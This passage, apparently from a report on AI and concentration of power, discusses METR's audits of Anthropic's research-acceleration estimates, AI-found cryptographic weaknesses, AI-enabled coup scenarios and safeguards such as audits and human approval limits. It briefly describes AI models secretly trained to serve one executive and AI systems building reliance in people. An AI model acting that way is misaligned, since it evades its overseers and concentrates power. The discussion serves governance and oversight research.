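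Anthropic's statements had been more cautious. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a figure above 2 was plausible. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

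There were earlier signs of trouble with these estimates. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff. Anthropic had claimed that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he was right, overall progress could have sped up by less, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

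Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say which findings depended on redacted material. It added that much of this material was open to several interpretations and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

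This is at most a partial case of an unrecognized advantage. People at Anthropic knew they might have passed a factor of 2, while readers of the public report had reason to think they hadn't. METR also compared Anthropic with Anthropic's own past, which doesn't show the size of its lead. In one year at double speed, a company would gain a year on a competitor still working at the old pace, but nothing on one that had sped up equally.

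The redactions have a reasonable purpose, since publishing the evidence could help other developers catch up and make the race faster. They may still add to the concentration of power, because they protect Anthropic's lead and leave governments to judge that lead from summaries.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human researchers, less than a year away. METR's estimates are too uncertain to support a date that precise. But a real acceleration in AI research would leave less time to find out who was ahead and by how much.

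### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages private and lets computers check who sent them. It relies on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knows, nobody can solve in a reasonable time. According to the companies, these weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed.

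The companies found them in the preceding months, while testing the cryptographic skills of unreleased models. They ran these tests to learn what the models could do before release and to give defenders time to prepare. They say they promptly told the US government and then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

The public first heard from the government on December 2, when three federal agencies referred to discoveries by American AI companies and found no immediate, widespread threat. One of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), also issued its own notice calling the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true, since a weakness might endanger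 very valuable secrets long before it affects ordinary users. On December 5, the companies confirmed that the agencies had been referring to their findings.

The companies have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, what methods they used, or exactly when they made the discoveries. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the findings would let someone read private messages, forge a signature, or only shorten a calculation that remains impractical. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, takes the statement as a strong sign that a general collapse of encryption is not imminent. The companies recommend a faster move to *post-quantum* cryptography, which uses newer methods based on different mathematics. They plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

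Before the tests, apparently neither the companies nor the people who relied on these algorithms knew about the weaknesses. The discovery gave two private firms knowledge that might have let them spy or steal, although nothing suggests that either firm wanted it for that purpose. Sharing it with the government was sensible but created another concentration of power, because the NSA collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems. Everyone else was advised to switch algorithms but did not receive the details needed to judge how urgent it was.

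Withholding the methods seems right, because publishing them would have helped attackers before most users could switch. The announcement still helps attackers, because a weakness is easier to find when you know it exists. The mathematician who got a public model to reproduce an OpenAI result in May 2026 was similarly helped by knowing that the result was possible. The companies acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Two American laboratories made discoveries of this kind within months, so others may soon do the same.

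### When somebody does have a plan

The companies could have kept their findings to themselves, and a different owner might have used them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could deliberately use AI to seize power. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. An executive at an AI developer might secretly train models to keep serving his interests after other organizations adopt them. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is much better than any other at hacking, weapons design or strategy.

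In these scenarios, people intend to seize power, and investigators can look for secret instructions or unusual access. Gradual disempowerment involves no conspiracy to uncover, but it can lead to a coup. Replacing people who could refuse an order makes a coup easier, even if the aim was to save money, and someone could later exploit the resulting concentration of power.

### Safeguards that do not depend on intent

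*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts safeguards partly by intent. Checking customers' identities and watching for malicious use help against people who mean harm. For unintentional harm, Chin recommends better accountability and investigations into why incidents happened. Measurable events should trigger safeguards against an unplanned concentration of power, without requiring proof of a company's or a model's intent.

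A reporting duty might require developers to tell a regulator whenever a model finds a serious weakness in widely used cryptography, or whenever they estimate that AI has sped up their research by more than a set amount. The regulator should ask for a range and a central estimate, so that a company can't answer "not yet" when its own staff think the threshold is within reach. Filing reports takes little effort, but whoever receives them will hold dangerous secrets and may be tempted to use them. The duty also can't cover abilities the developer hasn't noticed. Faster reporting can restrain people far from the centre, as Anderson's finding on the telegraph suggests, but only if someone has the authority to act on the reports.

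Outside audits help make those reports accurate. METR's work at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time in total, which is very little for a company of that size, and METR took no payment. The bigger drawback is the risk of leaking information that would help competitors or foreign governments. To address this, the auditor could give a regulator the complete evidence and publish only a summary. METR worked with Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic decided what to redact, so a legal right of access would make audits more dependable, but it would also give the regulator more secrets to protect.

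The most direct safeguard is to limit what AI systems may decide. A firm could let an AI agent spend up to a fixed amount and require a named person to approve anything above it. A government could reserve arrests and the use of force for human officials. These limits apply to all AI systems, which is useful when nobody can tell a well-behaved system from a dangerous one.

The strongest safeguards, such as requiring human approval, also cost the most. If human approval raises one firm's costs by 3% and its competitors don't adopt it, that firm may lose customers to them. A law that applies to all of them removes this disadvantage at home but not against foreign firms, and a military rival may be even less willing to slow down. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) accepts slower decisions in order to keep people able to govern. Sahoo's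 simulations suggest that weaker measures would only delay the loss of that ability by about a decade, but this estimate depends on the model's assumptions and deserves little weight.

Approval can also become a formality, because a reviewer who has agreed with an AI system a thousand times may stop checking. Oberman finds that a fixed cap on the AI's influence limits how much control a person can lose, and that erasing the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice already followed, and checking the AI's influence only at launch is not enough. An organization could test its reviewers by adding deliberate errors to the AI's work and counting how many they catch. It could also run without the system for a few days each year. That requires keeping and training staff who would otherwise seem unnecessary, which managers under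 pressure to cut costs will be reluctant to do.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the larger trend as well, for example by tracking AI's share of national output, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. With these measurements, a government could at least decide in advance at what level it would review or restrict further delegation. Nobody knows the right level, and by the time a level has proved too high, the people who would need to lower it may have less power to do so.
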